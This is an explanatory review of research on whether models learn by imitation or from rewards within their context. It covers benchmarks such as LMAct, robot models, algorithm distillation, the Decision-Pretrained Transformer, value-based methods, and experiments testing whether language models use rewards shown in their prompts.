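General-purpose language models have much longer contexts than Gato had. In the *LMAct* benchmark, Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues (2025) gave expert demonstrations of six simple tasks to eight leading models from 2024. For some models and tasks, the prompt held up to 512 complete episodes and a million tokens. The prompt didn't explain the rules or show any rewards.

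| Task | Best results among the models of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Finding a target on a grid | Most models largely solved it |
| Noughts and crosses against random play | OpenAI's o1 models were nearly optimal |
| Easy crosswords | o1 and o1-preview solved almost all |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | About half the expert's score |
| Chess against a very weak opponent | Models lost most games |
| The Atari game Phoenix | No model beat random play |

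More demonstrations usually made little difference, with some exceptions. Google's Gemini models improved steadily on the grid when they received the positions as coordinates, and two of the o1 models reached expert level at noughts and crosses with 256 demonstrations. But on the cheetah task, most models did best with one or two demonstrations and got worse with more, which Ruoss and colleagues call in-context interference.

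Ruoss and colleagues also ran a control in which the test episode was identical to the demonstration, so that copying was enough. All the models except o1-mini did well. The models could therefore find and repeat actions from a prompt, but they struggled to apply the demonstrations to new situations. The researchers mainly chose tasks in which the model sees everything the expert sees, so hidden expert knowledge doesn't explain this difficulty.

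LMAct's results may be weak partly because it picks its demonstrations at random. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that selecting demonstrations of tasks similar to the current one made language-model agents significantly better and more reliable. Short extracts chosen at each step also helped, with less overhead than another full demonstration. REGENT likewise selects relevant material at every step. Nobody has shown that selection would raise LMAct's scores, but relevance seems to matter more than quantity.

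Carelessly adding demonstrations to a model's context can make it perform worse. In *ICI-VLA* (2026), a robot model called VLA-0 averaged 94.5% on a standard set of simulated tasks. Its average fell to 71.5% when it was given retrieved demonstrations without the masking step that ICI-VLA uses.

The LMAct scores are two years old, and today's models are far more capable, so the scores can't show what current models do with demonstrations. *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on real robots. The model chose commands, such as moving a gripper to a given position, and ordinary control software carried them out. Without a demonstration, it failed all three attempts to pick up a red towel and all three to pick up a notebook. Given one video of a person doing the task, it succeeded in two of three attempts at each.

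These samples are very small. If the video made no difference and two of the six towel attempts were going to succeed anyway, there would be a one in five chance that both were in the video group. The results are less likely to be due to chance because the notebook task showed the same pattern and a bottle-opening task also showed improvement. Success at opening the bottle rose from none of three attempts to two of three with a robot video, and to three of three when the prompt also included the recorded actions. For a harder task with a plug, the paper's table lists two successes with recorded actions, but its text lists none. GPT-6 Astra was slow, averaging 19 minutes per towel attempt even with the video.

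*Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) cites a less encouraging recent finding, that a single demonstration brings no overall gain when a language model directly controls the robot. Together, these results suggest that current general models can use a demonstration on some tasks, but nobody yet knows how widely this holds.

### One demonstration for a robot model

The boldest claims for in-context imitation come from a developer describing its own product. In August 2026, Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* announced a robot model pretrained for more than eight months on recordings of physical activity. A user puts a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds into the model's 30-second context, and the robot attempts the task immediately. The average success rate was 59% across ten tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet.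 Ten weight updates on five minutes of data per task raised it to 83%.

Generalist AI says it didn't train GEN-1.5 to learn from its context and didn't build the test tasks into the pretraining data. ICRT's training data, by contrast, was arranged to make the prompt necessary. The company also reports that some demonstrations work when a person performs them by hand or when they come from a simulator, although the pretraining data contained no simulations.

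The company says the tasks are simple and short, and that skills learned in context are more brittle than those learned through weight updates. The announcement gives no success rate for the same tasks without a demonstration, so it is unclear how much of the 59% is due to the prompt. The company also likens the process to reminding the model of "something it nearly knows", which is the recognition account of in-context learning applied to movement. ICRT, REGENT and GEN-1.5 all fit this account fairly well, because in each case the demonstration indicates which behaviour to produce and the model adapts it to a new scene.

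### Rewards and undemonstrated skills

None of these results shows a model improving from its own rewards. LMAct withheld rewards. One version of REGENT takes the previous reward as input along with each situation, but the version for another set of games adapts to unseen games without it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all three attempts at each of two tasks when its context included the outcomes of its earlier actions. But Cheng and colleagues report no comparison without that history, and a record of what has already happened would help a robot finish a task even if the robot learned nothing from success or failure.

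There is slightly more evidence of behaviour that nobody demonstrated. After separate demonstrations of unzipping a pouch and taking money out of it, GEN-1.5 did both in sequence and produced the connecting movements itself. Generalist AI also updated the model's weights on five minutes of people sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. When the robot had a dustpan instead, it used the dustpan to lift the block and tip it into the bowl. The company searched descriptions of 1.9 million pretraining scenes and found nothing closely similar.

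A search of written descriptions could miss a relevant scene, and lifting and tipping are presumably common in recordings from homes and warehouses. The dustpan example looks like skill generalisation, which combines familiar parts into a new whole. It still falls far short of discovering trial and error in the bandit task after training only on demonstrations by experts who already knew the best arm.

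## Training on records of learning and on optimal actions

Recordings of an expert who already knows the best arm of a bandit contain no examples of anyone searching for it. Researchers have changed the training data in two ways to fix this. One is to record a beginner's whole learning process and train a model to predict the beginner's actions. The other is to take records of play, good or bad, and train a model to predict the action that would have been best. Both methods use ordinary supervised prediction and can produce models that get better at a new task as rewards accumulate in their context.

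### Copying a learner

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, introduced the first method. Algorithm distillation has four steps:

1. A program picks a task, such as finding a hidden goal in a room, and runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on it from scratch. It saves every observation, action and reward in order, from the first clumsy attempts to the last good ones.
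2. The program does the same for many other tasks, which gives it one learning history per task.
3. A transformer reads a stretch of one history covering several episodes (an episode is one attempt, after which the task starts again) and learns to predict each action from what came before.
4. On a new task, the transformer starts with an empty context and acts on its own predictions. The program adds each action and reward to the context and drops the oldest entries when it is full. The weights stay fixed.

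The loss is that of behaviour cloning, with a history in place of a single situation:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\big(a^{(n)}_t \mid h^{(n)}_{t-1},\, o^{(n)}_t\big).$$

Here $n$ indexes the histories, $a_t$ is the learner's action at step $t$, $o_t$ is what it observed, and $h_{t-1}$ is everything earlier in the same history. Learners tend to improve, so when a transformer's context contains three poor episodes, its most accurate prediction for the fourth is slightly better play.

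The bandit learner described earlier pulls a random arm 10% of the time. A perfect copy of it would eventually earn 0.71 per pull, even though the loss does not include reward.

Training on records of a learner also avoids self-delusion, at least in principle. Unlike the expert's pulls, a learner's pull depends only on earlier pulls and payouts. These are already in the context, so the pull adds no evidence about the machine. The two updating formulas then agree, and the model can safely treat its own actions as if the learner had taken them. This holds exactly only if the context contains everything that influenced the learner, but real learners' weights also reflect episodes that are no longer in the context.

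### Contexts that span episodes

A learner's policy changes little within one episode. A model whose context covers only part of an episode can therefore infer how good the learner currently is, but not how it improves. When Laskin and colleagues varied the length of the context, the first signs of learning appeared at roughly one episode, and near-optimal learning needed two to four. They suggest this is why earlier models did not learn by trial and error. Decision Transformer, for example, had a context of only 10 to 17 steps in Atari games that can last for thousands.

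A long context isn't enough by itself. As a control, Laskin and colleagues trained the same network, with the same context length and reward inputs, on expert play only. In most settings this "expert distillation" model failed to explore, and its performance stayed flat or got worse as it gained experience. They explain that a new task requires exploration, which the expert data never showed. Self-delusion may also have contributed, since the model had only seen actions chosen by someone who knew where the goal was.

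The most informative test was a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. The source learner was UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard algorithm that pulls the arm with the highest plausible average reward. The odd-numbered arms were the rewarding ones 95% of the time during training, but in the test the even-numbered arms were. A model that had learned only to prefer odd arms would do badly, but the distilled model did nearly as well as UCB. RL², which trains a network by reinforcement learning to adapt within its context, learned well on bandits like those in training but did less well when the pattern was reversed.

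The other tasks required the model to find hidden targets. In Dark Room, the model observes only its own position on a nine-by-nine grid and gets a reward for each step it spends on a hidden goal. In Key-to-Door, it must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Their positions can be combined into 6,561 different tasks, and the training data included fewer than 2,000 of them. Watermaze is a three-dimensional search task in which the model receives camera images. The distilled model improved from its own experience in all of these tasks. It matched RL² on the grid tasks and came within 13% of it in Watermaze.

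Laskin and colleagues also prompted models with play from a half-trained learner. The model trained on experts continued to play about as well as the examples in its prompt. The distilled model improved on them until its play was nearly optimal, and it got there sooner when the examples were better.

Learning in context required many training tasks, as it did in Kirsch and colleagues' experiments with scrambled digits. Models trained on 1, 9 or 18 versions of Key-to-Door showed no learning on new versions. Those trained on 37 to 151 versions learned a little, and those trained on 1,212 or 2,424 did best.

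### Learning faster than the source

The distilled models needed much less experience than the algorithms they copied, because of how the researchers stored the data. For the grid tasks, the source algorithm ran 100 players in parallel and pooled their experience, but the researchers saved each player's history separately. Each history therefore shows one player improving at a pace that required experience from all 100, and the transformer learns to improve at that pace from a single player's experience.

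When the source had only one player, the researchers got a similar effect by keeping every tenth episode, which shortened each history from 2,000 episodes to 200. The transformer then had to predict, from one episode to the next, an improvement that had taken the source ten episodes.

So the learning sped up because the researchers edited the records, not because the model found a faster method. But the editing could only work because the transformer had been trained on thousands of histories of similar tasks and had learned, for instance, that there would be one hidden goal that didn't move, whereas the source started from nothing on every task. The source algorithms still performed slightly better in the end than the model that copied them.

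### Histories made from noise

Training thousands of separate learners takes a lot of compute, and reinforcement learning is unstable. In *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2024) simulated the learning records instead. They made a competent demonstrator choose a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. Over each record, $\varepsilon$ falls gradually from 1, where play is completely random, to 0. The record looks like a beginner becoming an expert, although no learning took place.

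Transformers trained on these records learned to find unseen goals in the grid tasks. The researchers then stopped the noise from falling to zero, so that even the best play in the data was poor:

| Task | Best policy in the data | Model on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 6.36 | 14.08 |
| Key-to-Door | 1.00 | 1.74 |
| Watermaze | 0.52 | 0.92 |

In Dark Room, the demonstrator earned 40% of the optimal return and the model reached nearly 90%. Zisman and colleagues take this as evidence that in-context learners can outperform their data without seeing optimal play. They are right, but part of the gain may come from smoothing out the demonstrator's errors, as the chess models did. In the five-armed bandit, a player who pulls the best arm half the time and a random arm the other half pulls the arms in exactly the same proportions as the expert, so a model can beat this player too by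 always pulling the arm the player pulls most often.

Artificial histories also bring hidden knowledge back into the data, because the demonstrator knows the goal from the start. The demonstrator's early actions are random and reveal nothing about the goal, so a model has to learn from rewards at that stage. Halfway through, when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, a pull by the demonstrator again multiplies an arm's odds of being the best by six. A model that treats its own pulls as the same evidence can become too confident in an arm just because it pulled that arm. This evidently did little harm in the grid tasks, where a reward always means that the model has reached a goal.

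### Predicting the optimal action

The second method changes what the model predicts. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, call it the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, or DPT. Each training example has three parts:

- a set of interactions with one task, recording situations, actions, rewards and what happened next;
- a query state, meaning a situation in which the model must now choose;
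- a label, which is the optimal action for that task in the query state.

The interactions can come from random play, an expert or a learner. The model uses the recorded actions only to work out which task it is facing, and never has to predict them. At test time it can receive a fixed set of interactions, or it can start with none, act on its own predictions and add the results to its context.

Training on optimal actions requires knowing the optimal action for every training task. In the bandit and Dark Room experiments, the programs that ran the tasks contained this information, as the best arm of each machine or the location of the goal. When the optimal action is unknown, a trained agent's actions can serve as labels instead. Lee and colleagues used the standard algorithm PPO to train separate agents on 80 Dark Room tasks for 1,000 episodes each, and took both the labels and the interactions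 from them. The resulting model did about as well as the one trained on perfect labels, and better than algorithm distillation, which uses the same kind of data differently.

If the interactions in the five-armed bandit come from a player who doesn't know the best arm, a model that predicts the label perfectly follows the intervention formula, and nobody has to query an expert about the model's own play. After one pull of arm 3 that gives no reward, the model assigns that arm a probability of 0.08 and each of the others 0.23.

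If the model samples its next pull from these probabilities, it is doing Thompson sampling, known more generally as posterior sampling in tasks with many steps. As *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) points out, the model forms its beliefs about the task only implicitly. Exploration comes from uncertainty, so the model keeps trying arms that could still be the best and stops exploring as evidence accumulates.

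The table compares how a model would perform on the same bandit after training on different kinds of data, assuming the model fits its data perfectly and samples its pulls from its predictions.

| Training data | Average reward per pull in the long run |
|---|---|
| Recordings of the expert | 0.55 if the model settles on the right arm, 0.30 if it settles on a wrong one |
| The expert's answers to the model's own play (counterfactual teaching) | 0.55 |
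| Histories of a learner that keeps pulling random arms 10% of the time | 0.71 |
| Optimal-action labels | 0.75 |

Lee and colleagues' own bandits also had five arms, but each arm's average payout was a random number between 0 and 1, and the payouts were noisy. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm. Over 500 pulls, DPT's regret matched that of UCB and Thompson sampling, two algorithms designed for exploration, although DPT wasn't explicitly trained to explore. It also coped with noise levels absent from its training data.

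In Dark Room, with a ten-by-ten grid and held-out goals, the researchers gave DPT records of random play with an average return of 1.1, and DPT achieved a return of 61.5. If the random player had reached the goal even once, DPT went straight to it. Algorithm distillation did worse with the same records because it learns to play somewhat better than the play in its records, not optimally.

DPT can also exploit regularities that the recorded players missed. In one experiment, each arm's average payout depended on a few hidden features, so pulling one arm gave information about others. The recorded interactions came from a version of Thompson sampling that treated every arm separately. DPT did much better than this source and nearly as well as an algorithm that was given the features in advance. Lee and colleagues describe this as going beyond the quality of the pretraining data. DPT did outperform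 the recorded play, but its training labels were always optimal actions, and the model presumably learned from them how the arms were related.

### How close DPT comes to posterior sampling

Lee and colleagues prove that DPT performs posterior sampling exactly under two main conditions. The model must fit its training distribution perfectly, and the interactions must be "compliant", meaning that the players who produced them chose actions based only on what they had observed. Expert demonstrations aren't compliant, because the expert's choices depend on hidden knowledge. A version of DPT trained on many expert records became more cautious and favoured arms with plenty of evidence behind them. For tasks with several steps, the proof also requires a small change to training that the experiments left out.

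Trained models don't meet the first condition exactly. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested them on two properties any posterior sampler must have. One is that only the relevant totals matter, such as each arm's number of pulls and total reward. The other is the martingale property (no predictable drift in the forecasts), which they tested on continuations the models generated themselves.

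DPT failed the first test in every setting. The second test requires reward predictions, and DPT predicts only actions, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that also predict rewards. Both variants failed the first test and nearly all of the martingale tests. A network designed to ignore the order of the records passed when the researchers shuffled them, but failed when they replaced each arm's rewards with different numbers that had the same average.

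These failures are weaker evidence of poor performance than the tiny p-values might suggest. Each test used 5,000 samples, enough to detect even a small systematic deviation, and one variant that failed had regret close to that of Thompson sampling. These models therefore seem to be approximate posterior samplers on simple bandits, but a guarantee for exact posterior sampling doesn't automatically apply to them.

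### From Vintix to Vintix II

Grid rooms and bandits are very small problems. A 2025 model called Vintix applied algorithm distillation to a mixture of robot and control tasks. It did well on its training tasks but poorly on unseen ones. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) switched to DPT and increased the scale. They trained a model with 928 million parameters on 709.7 million steps from 209 tasks in ten domains, and kept 46 further tasks for testing.

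Vintix II recorded the interactions by adding decreasing noise to demonstrators, much as Zisman and colleagues did, and labelled each situation with the demonstrator's own action. The actions are continuous quantities such as forces, which creates a problem that doesn't arise in bandits. If a robot can go round an obstacle on either side, the average of the two good actions leads straight into it. Vintix II therefore generates an action by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in several small steps towards one of the plausible choices.

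A score of 0% matches random play, and 100% matches the demonstrator. The table covers held-out tasks in the seven domains for which the researchers give figures in the text.

| Domain | With demonstrations in the context | Starting from an empty context |
|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive (driving) | 102% | About the same |
| ControlGym (control of physical systems) | 100% | About the same |
| SinerGym (heating and cooling of buildings) | 92% | About the same |
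| CityLearn (energy use in groups of buildings) | 78% | About the same |
| MuJoCo (simulated bodies with altered physics) | 4% better than Vintix | About the same |
| Bi-DexHands (two robot hands) | 17% better than Vintix | Worse |
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 63% better than Vintix, 8.2% better than REGENT | Worse |

The Meta-World comparison with REGENT, which retrieves and copies similar situations, covers only five tasks, and the two systems' scores are relative to different demonstrators. In another Meta-World test, with familiar tasks but new goal positions, Vintix II scored 85% without any demonstrations, three points more than REGENT scored with 100.

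The figures in the right-hand column don't establish that Vintix II learned most of the unseen tasks from rewards. On training tasks in four of the domains, the model performed close to the demonstrator's level in its first episode, before it had much experience to learn from. If a held-out driving task resembles the training ones, a good general driving policy would score well on it with or without demonstrations. Performance rose over successive episodes on the training tasks in most domains, which fits learning from context but doesn't show that the rewards caused the improvement.

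The researchers also show that the model's choices narrow as they lengthen the demonstration in its context to as many as 500 steps. They interpret this as a sign of posterior sampling, but the choices of a model that only imitated the demonstration would also narrow as the demonstration got longer.

Polubarov and colleagues acknowledge several limits of Vintix II. A score of 100% means the model matched the demonstrator, so it doesn't measure how much better a model could do. Each group of tasks with the same kinds of observations and actions has its own input and output networks, so the model can't operate a completely new kind of machine. They also say its ability to explore is limited, as seen where it does worse without demonstrations. The training data may be part of the reason, because the noisy demonstrators had already mastered each task. Their records therefore aren't compliant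 in Lee and colleagues' sense, and the proof of posterior sampling doesn't cover them. Nobody has yet tested whether training Vintix II on records from players who didn't know the task would make it explore better.

### Adding value estimates

All of these methods need an agent that is good at the training tasks, or at least becomes good at them. Often the only available records are of mediocre play. Training a model to predict the actions in such records does not train it to play better, so some researchers train it to predict the value of actions instead.

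Run and Ding's survey describes several methods of this kind, including work by Tarasov and colleagues (2025), who found that training with Q-learning improved in-context reinforcement learning from recorded data. A model that only predicts actions may keep repeating old behaviour after the rewards change, while one that estimates values can adjust. But Run and Ding warn that value estimates are only as good as the records used to make them. If the context contains material from the wrong task, the model will assign high confidence to the wrong action.

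Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, give the most detailed analysis. Their model reads the history so far and estimates the total future reward of each action. The training target for the recorded action is

$$y_t = r_t + \max_{a'} \hat Q(C_{t+1}, a'),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward that followed, $C_{t+1}$ is the context with that step added, and $\hat Q$ is the model's own current estimate. At test time the model takes the action with the highest estimate.

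A two-pull version of the five-armed bandit shows how this can outperform the player who produced the data. Suppose that player pulls at random and earns an average of 0.35 per pull. A model that imitated the player would earn the same, because it would ignore the result of the first pull. Instead, the model learns from the records that after a success the same arm is worth 0.46 on average, and that after a failure each untried arm is worth 0.37. Choosing the better option each time earns an average of 0.40 on the second pull. The target for the first pull then includes this 0.40 instead of the random player's 0.35, so the model's estimate of the first pull's value also reflects the information it provides.

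Lin and colleagues compared this with cloning in bandits with ten arms and 200 pulls. Their model did better than the clone on data from both random play and a good bandit algorithm. Its performance was stable as the share of good data fell, while the clone's depended heavily on that share. The clone predicted the recorded actions, so this isn't a comparison with DPT, which uses optimal labels. In Dark Room, their model earned 14.5 after training on random play but only 0.4 without the context, so it was relying on its experience in the task.

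This method can learn from poor play, but the records need to cover the possible actions. Records of random play are useful because random players try everything. If an action never occurs in the records, nothing corrects the model's estimate of its value, and the maximum in the formula tends to select estimates that are too high. Lin and colleagues found that their safeguards reduced this overestimation but didn't eliminate it. The method also had trouble with expert records of Key-to-Door, where rewards are very rare. The theoretical guarantee requires the data to cover what an optimal player would do, and it includes an error term that more data alone won't remove.

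SPICE, from Berkes, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning through Bayesian Fusion of Context and Value Prior*, leaves less to the network. Several value estimators share one transformer, and the spread of their answers measures how uncertain the model is. At test time, an explicit formula combines their average with the evidence in the context. For a bandit arm it is

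$$m = \frac{N\mu_0 + n\bar r}{N + n},$$

where $\mu_0$ is the estimate from pretraining, $\bar r$ is the average payout over $n$ pulls on the new machine, and $N$ is the number of pulls that the pretraining estimate counts for. Suppose pretraining on poor data suggests that an arm pays 0.60, with $N = 4$, when it really pays 0.25. After 12 pulls with three payouts, the estimate has dropped to 0.34. SPICE then adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's estimate and pulls the arm with the highest total, as UCB does.

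Berkes and colleagues prove that regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of pulls, the same rate as UCB, however bad the pretraining was. A wrong estimate adds a fixed amount of regret, at most 5.6 lost rewards for the arm in the example. This amount covers only wrong estimates of the inferior arms. If pretraining confidently underrates the best arm, SPICE may take a long time to try it, and the bound includes that loss only in an unspecified constant. The researchers report near-optimal decisions on unseen bandit and grid tasks, with much less regret than earlier methods.

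SPICE explores using rules its designers wrote for combining evidence and choosing actions, so its exploration is neither imitated nor learned. The network supplies the starting estimates and a measure of which situations are alike.

### Whether predicting improvement is imitation

Algorithm distillation and DPT are both trained with an imitation loss, but they go beyond copying in the third of the four senses set out at the start, because they use their own rewards to improve on held-out tasks. The bandit with the reversed arms is good evidence of this, since no habit the model could have memorised would have helped it there.

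The two descriptions are compatible because the model copies a rule for turning experience into actions. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) explicitly treats such models as imitators of an "expert algorithm", with DPT as a special case. A model that has copied such a rule will respond to previously unseen rewards, just as someone who has memorised the procedure for long division can divide new numbers.

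Whether these models show behaviour that no demonstrator showed, the fourth sense, depends on the method. Models trained by algorithm distillation mostly do not. The source learner explored, kept track of rewards and settled on what worked, and the model does the same, if sometimes faster. DPT has a stronger claim, because its training data can consist entirely of random play labelled with optimal actions, and so need not contain any examples of sensible exploration. The model learns to explore because the same context can come from several tasks with different labels, and the best prediction spreads its probability over those labels. DPT still depends on the quality of its labels. If they came from a mediocre agent, a perfect predictor would learn to predict what that agent would do.

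The learner that pulls a random arm 10% of the time shows how copying a learning rule differs from pursuing reward. Once the best arm is obvious, those random pulls only lower the return, so a model trained on the control objective would stop making them. A model trained to predict the learner has to keep making them, because dropping them would raise its loss.

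## Whether language models learn from rewards in their prompt

Algorithm distillation and DPT produce models that learn from rewards because their training data were designed to teach this. General-purpose language models usually have no such training, but developers often have them work by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the attempt and its score go into the prompt for the next try, while the weights stay fixed. Later attempts are often better, but this doesn't prove that the scores helped, because the earlier attempts also add information to the prompt.

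### Better answers after many scored attempts

*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that the scores do help. The researchers labelled each score "Reward" and gave the model no written advice on its answers. In their most successful version, the prompt alternated between asking for an answer unlike any earlier one and asking for the best answer the model could give in light of the highest-scoring earlier ones.

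One of their tasks was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated its own steps from 0 to 3, and these ratings served as the rewards. Within 50 tries, it had solved 90% of 100 problems at least once. When it instead generated answers independently and a perfect checker picked the best, it solved only 49%. A program checked the final arithmetic, so the improvement was real even though the model produced its own rewards.

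In ScienceWorld, a text game made up of school science experiments, the method did about 20% better than the alternatives after enough tries. It usually led on competition mathematics too. One exception was Qwen3-32B in its thinking mode, which solved 80% of one set of problems with the method and 83% with Self-Refine, where the model criticises and revises its own answers.

Performance fell when Song and colleagues set every reward to zero. This suggests the rewards mattered, but a prompt full of zeros isn't neutral, because it implies that every attempt failed. A better test used research papers published after the model's training data ended. The model tried to write their abstracts, and the only feedback it received was a score for how much of the real wording it had matched. Its score kept rising over 200 attempts, while scores from independent sampling soon levelled off. The model couldn't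 have memorised these abstracts, so it was probably using the scores, although the score can also rise just because a text gets longer.

### Keeping only the successes

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) tests models on classifying thousands of short questions. In the Banking77 dataset, the model reads a bank customer's query and names its category, such as "declined transfer", without seeing the list of 77 categories. The model then receives a message indicating whether its answer was right.

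When the prompt contained all recent attempts, the models learned little or nothing. They learned much more when a program discarded the wrong answers and put a random tenth of the right ones into each new prompt. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on Banking77 then rose from 6.2% to 72.2%. It reached 86.2% when given as many correctly labelled examples as would fit in the prompt.

The table shows how another model, Llama 3.1 8B, performed when Monea and colleagues varied the feedback. The model started at 17.2%, and every version used the random selection.

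| Past attempts available to the prompt | Final accuracy on Banking77 |
|---|---|
| Right answers only | 66.0% |
| All answers, with true feedback | 45.8% |
| All answers, with a tenth of the feedback reversed | 39.4% |
| All answers, without feedback | 30.8% |
| All answers, with all feedback reversed | 28.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 21.4% |

True feedback beat reversed feedback by almost 18 percentage points, so the model did use it. The model also rose from 17.2% to 30.8% without rewards, so seeing its own unmarked answers evidently helped too. That rise doesn't fit Monea and colleagues' description of the gains without rewards as negligible. The evidence for rewards is clearer when the category names are meaningless codes. With those names, Llama rose from 0.8% to 27.6% on a set with 150 categories, and models did not improve at all without feedback.

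The best results came from showing the model only right answers, but much of that improvement comes from the program that selects them. Suppose a prompt contains a long record of random pulls in the five-armed bandit, and a program deletes every pull that earned no reward. The best arm accounts for 43% of the remaining pulls. A model that chooses each arm in proportion to its share of those pulls earns an average reward of 0.46 per pull, up from 0.35 for random pulls. If the program filters the model's new pulls in the same way, the average rises to 0.60 in the next round and 0.69 in the one after. The model improves without using any rewards itself, because the program has already used them to select the pulls it copies.

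Monea and colleagues emphasise that a model learning from rewards has to find the right answers by trying things, whereas in ordinary in-context learning someone supplies them. The difference is real, but random sampling can give the model varied answers to try. They also conclude that language models have trouble learning from their mistakes unless the models reason about them explicitly.

### Exploration in bandits

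In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models explore without special training. Their main bandit had five arms. One gave a reward with probability 0.6, and each of the others did so with probability 0.4. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with many prompts.

Most combinations of model and prompt failed. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 pulled the best arm only a handful of times in more than 60% of its 500-pull runs. It tended to settle on one arm early. With some prompts that asked for a probability for each arm, GPT-4 instead pulled all the arms about equally often.

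GPT-4 explored reliably only when the prompt hinted that it should explore, a program summarised the history as an average for each arm, and the model reasoned in writing before choosing. With all three, in 3% of 40 runs it never chose the best arm during the second half. This rose to 12% without the summary, and was 47% for an algorithm that tries each arm once and then always pulls the one with the highest average.

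The models did better on an easier bandit, with four arms and the same payouts as in the running example (0.75 and 0.25). With most prompts, GPT-4 avoided getting stuck, but mainly by choosing the arm that had done best so far, which usually works when the difference between arms is large. Success on an easy bandit is therefore weak evidence of deliberate exploration.

These models are now very old. As summarized in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), Nie and colleagues (2025) improved exploration with fine-tuning and with help from standard algorithms, and Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) improved it by having a language model explicitly carry out posterior sampling. Park and colleagues (2026) still found systematic inefficiencies in how models balance exploring with using what they know. Some of the gap may come from the format, because language models must express their choices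 in text. According to *DORA Explorer* (2026), which reuses Krishnamurthy and colleagues' type of bandit, this adds randomness and malformed answers that ordinary bandit algorithms don't produce.

Newer models can explore much more thoroughly in other settings. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) placed models in three environments without a task and let them take up to 100 steps. GPT-4.1 found between 39% and 58% of the important places, objects and situations, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found between 83% and 97%. But this test had no rewards, so it doesn't show whether Claude would find the best arm of a difficult bandit.

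### Changing the rewards

In October 2026, Kwon and colleagues at the Korean university KAIST published the most direct test of whether rewards cause the improvement, in a paper that also appears under the title *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement*. Qwen-3.5-9B made 50 attempts at each of 80 short programming problems, 40 from each of two sets, and ten attempts at each of 40 ScienceWorld tasks. Its prompt contained earlier attempts with true rewards, random rewards, no rewards, or reversed rewards, which gave the best attempt the worst score.

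All four versions did clearly better than attempts without any history, and their improvement curves were almost the same. On the programming tasks, reversed rewards did slightly worse than true ones. True rewards beat random or missing ones there by at most 3.7 percentage points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. However, the 95% confidence interval for the largest difference runs from −5.6 to 13 points, so true rewards could still have a useful effect. The significance tests also leave out reversed rewards, which should have done the most harm.

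In these runs, each version built up its own set of attempts, so Kwon and colleagues ran a second test in which every version had the same five attempts and only the rewards differed. They tested six models on 60 programming problems, giving 360 problem-model pairs. They called a pair reward-sensitive if the model did better with true rewards than with random rewards, with reversed rewards and with no history.

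| Result | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement from the history | 213 | 59.2% |
| Improvement, but true rewards were not the best version | 133 | 36.9% |
| Reward-sensitive improvement | 14 | 3.9% |

The 14 reward-sensitive pairs are weaker evidence against an effect of rewards than they seem. Rewards could only have made a difference in the 147 pairs that showed any improvement, and 14 is about 10% of those. If rewards made no difference and the versions never tied, true rewards would come out best at least a third of the time by luck. The observed share is probably lower because many versions tied, and a tie between true and false rewards counts as not reward-sensitive. Also, if all five attempts at a problem had the same score, the model couldn't use even true rewards to pick one to follow. When attempts accumulated, as many as half of the improving problems in one programming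 set were reward-sensitive.

### How often the model copied itself

Kwon and colleagues then looked at how Qwen-3.5-9B responded to individual attempts in its prompt. They gave it ten attempts at a programming problem, generated 500 new answers for each version of the prompt, and counted how many had the same code structure as the best or worst attempt.

| Prompt | Answers copying the worst attempt | Answers copying the best attempt |
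|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ten attempts without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Ten attempts with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| True rewards, with that attempt moved to the start | 2.4% | 5.5% |
| True rewards, with that attempt moved to the end | 3.2% | 13.2% |

(An appendix gives 14.9% instead of 13.2%.)

Showing the model an attempt, even a bad one, made it more likely to produce that attempt again. The share of answers that matched any of the ten attempts was 16.3% with no history, 34.3% with the attempts alone, and 30.5% with the attempts and their true rewards. It was still about 27% when every attempt was marked as a failure. Telling the model to try something different hardly changed the share.

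True rewards made the model copy the best attempt more and the worst attempt less, as expected if it were learning from them, but the effect was small. Kwon and colleagues measured copying by how much showing an attempt in the prompt raised the probability that the model would produce it again. Showing the worst attempt raised its log-probability by 0.416 per token, making each token about 1.5 times as likely on a geometric average. Adding a reward changed this increase by at most 0.058, or 14%.

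The 14% compares having a reward with having none. Changing the worst attempt's label from false to true moved the measure by 0.114, or 27%. The results for the best attempt also differ when measured by how often the model actually copied it. Showing the best attempt without rewards raised its share of answers by 0.7 percentage points, and adding true rewards raised it by another 1.2. By that measure, adding the rewards had a larger effect than showing the attempt, although the percentages are so small that the difference may be noise.

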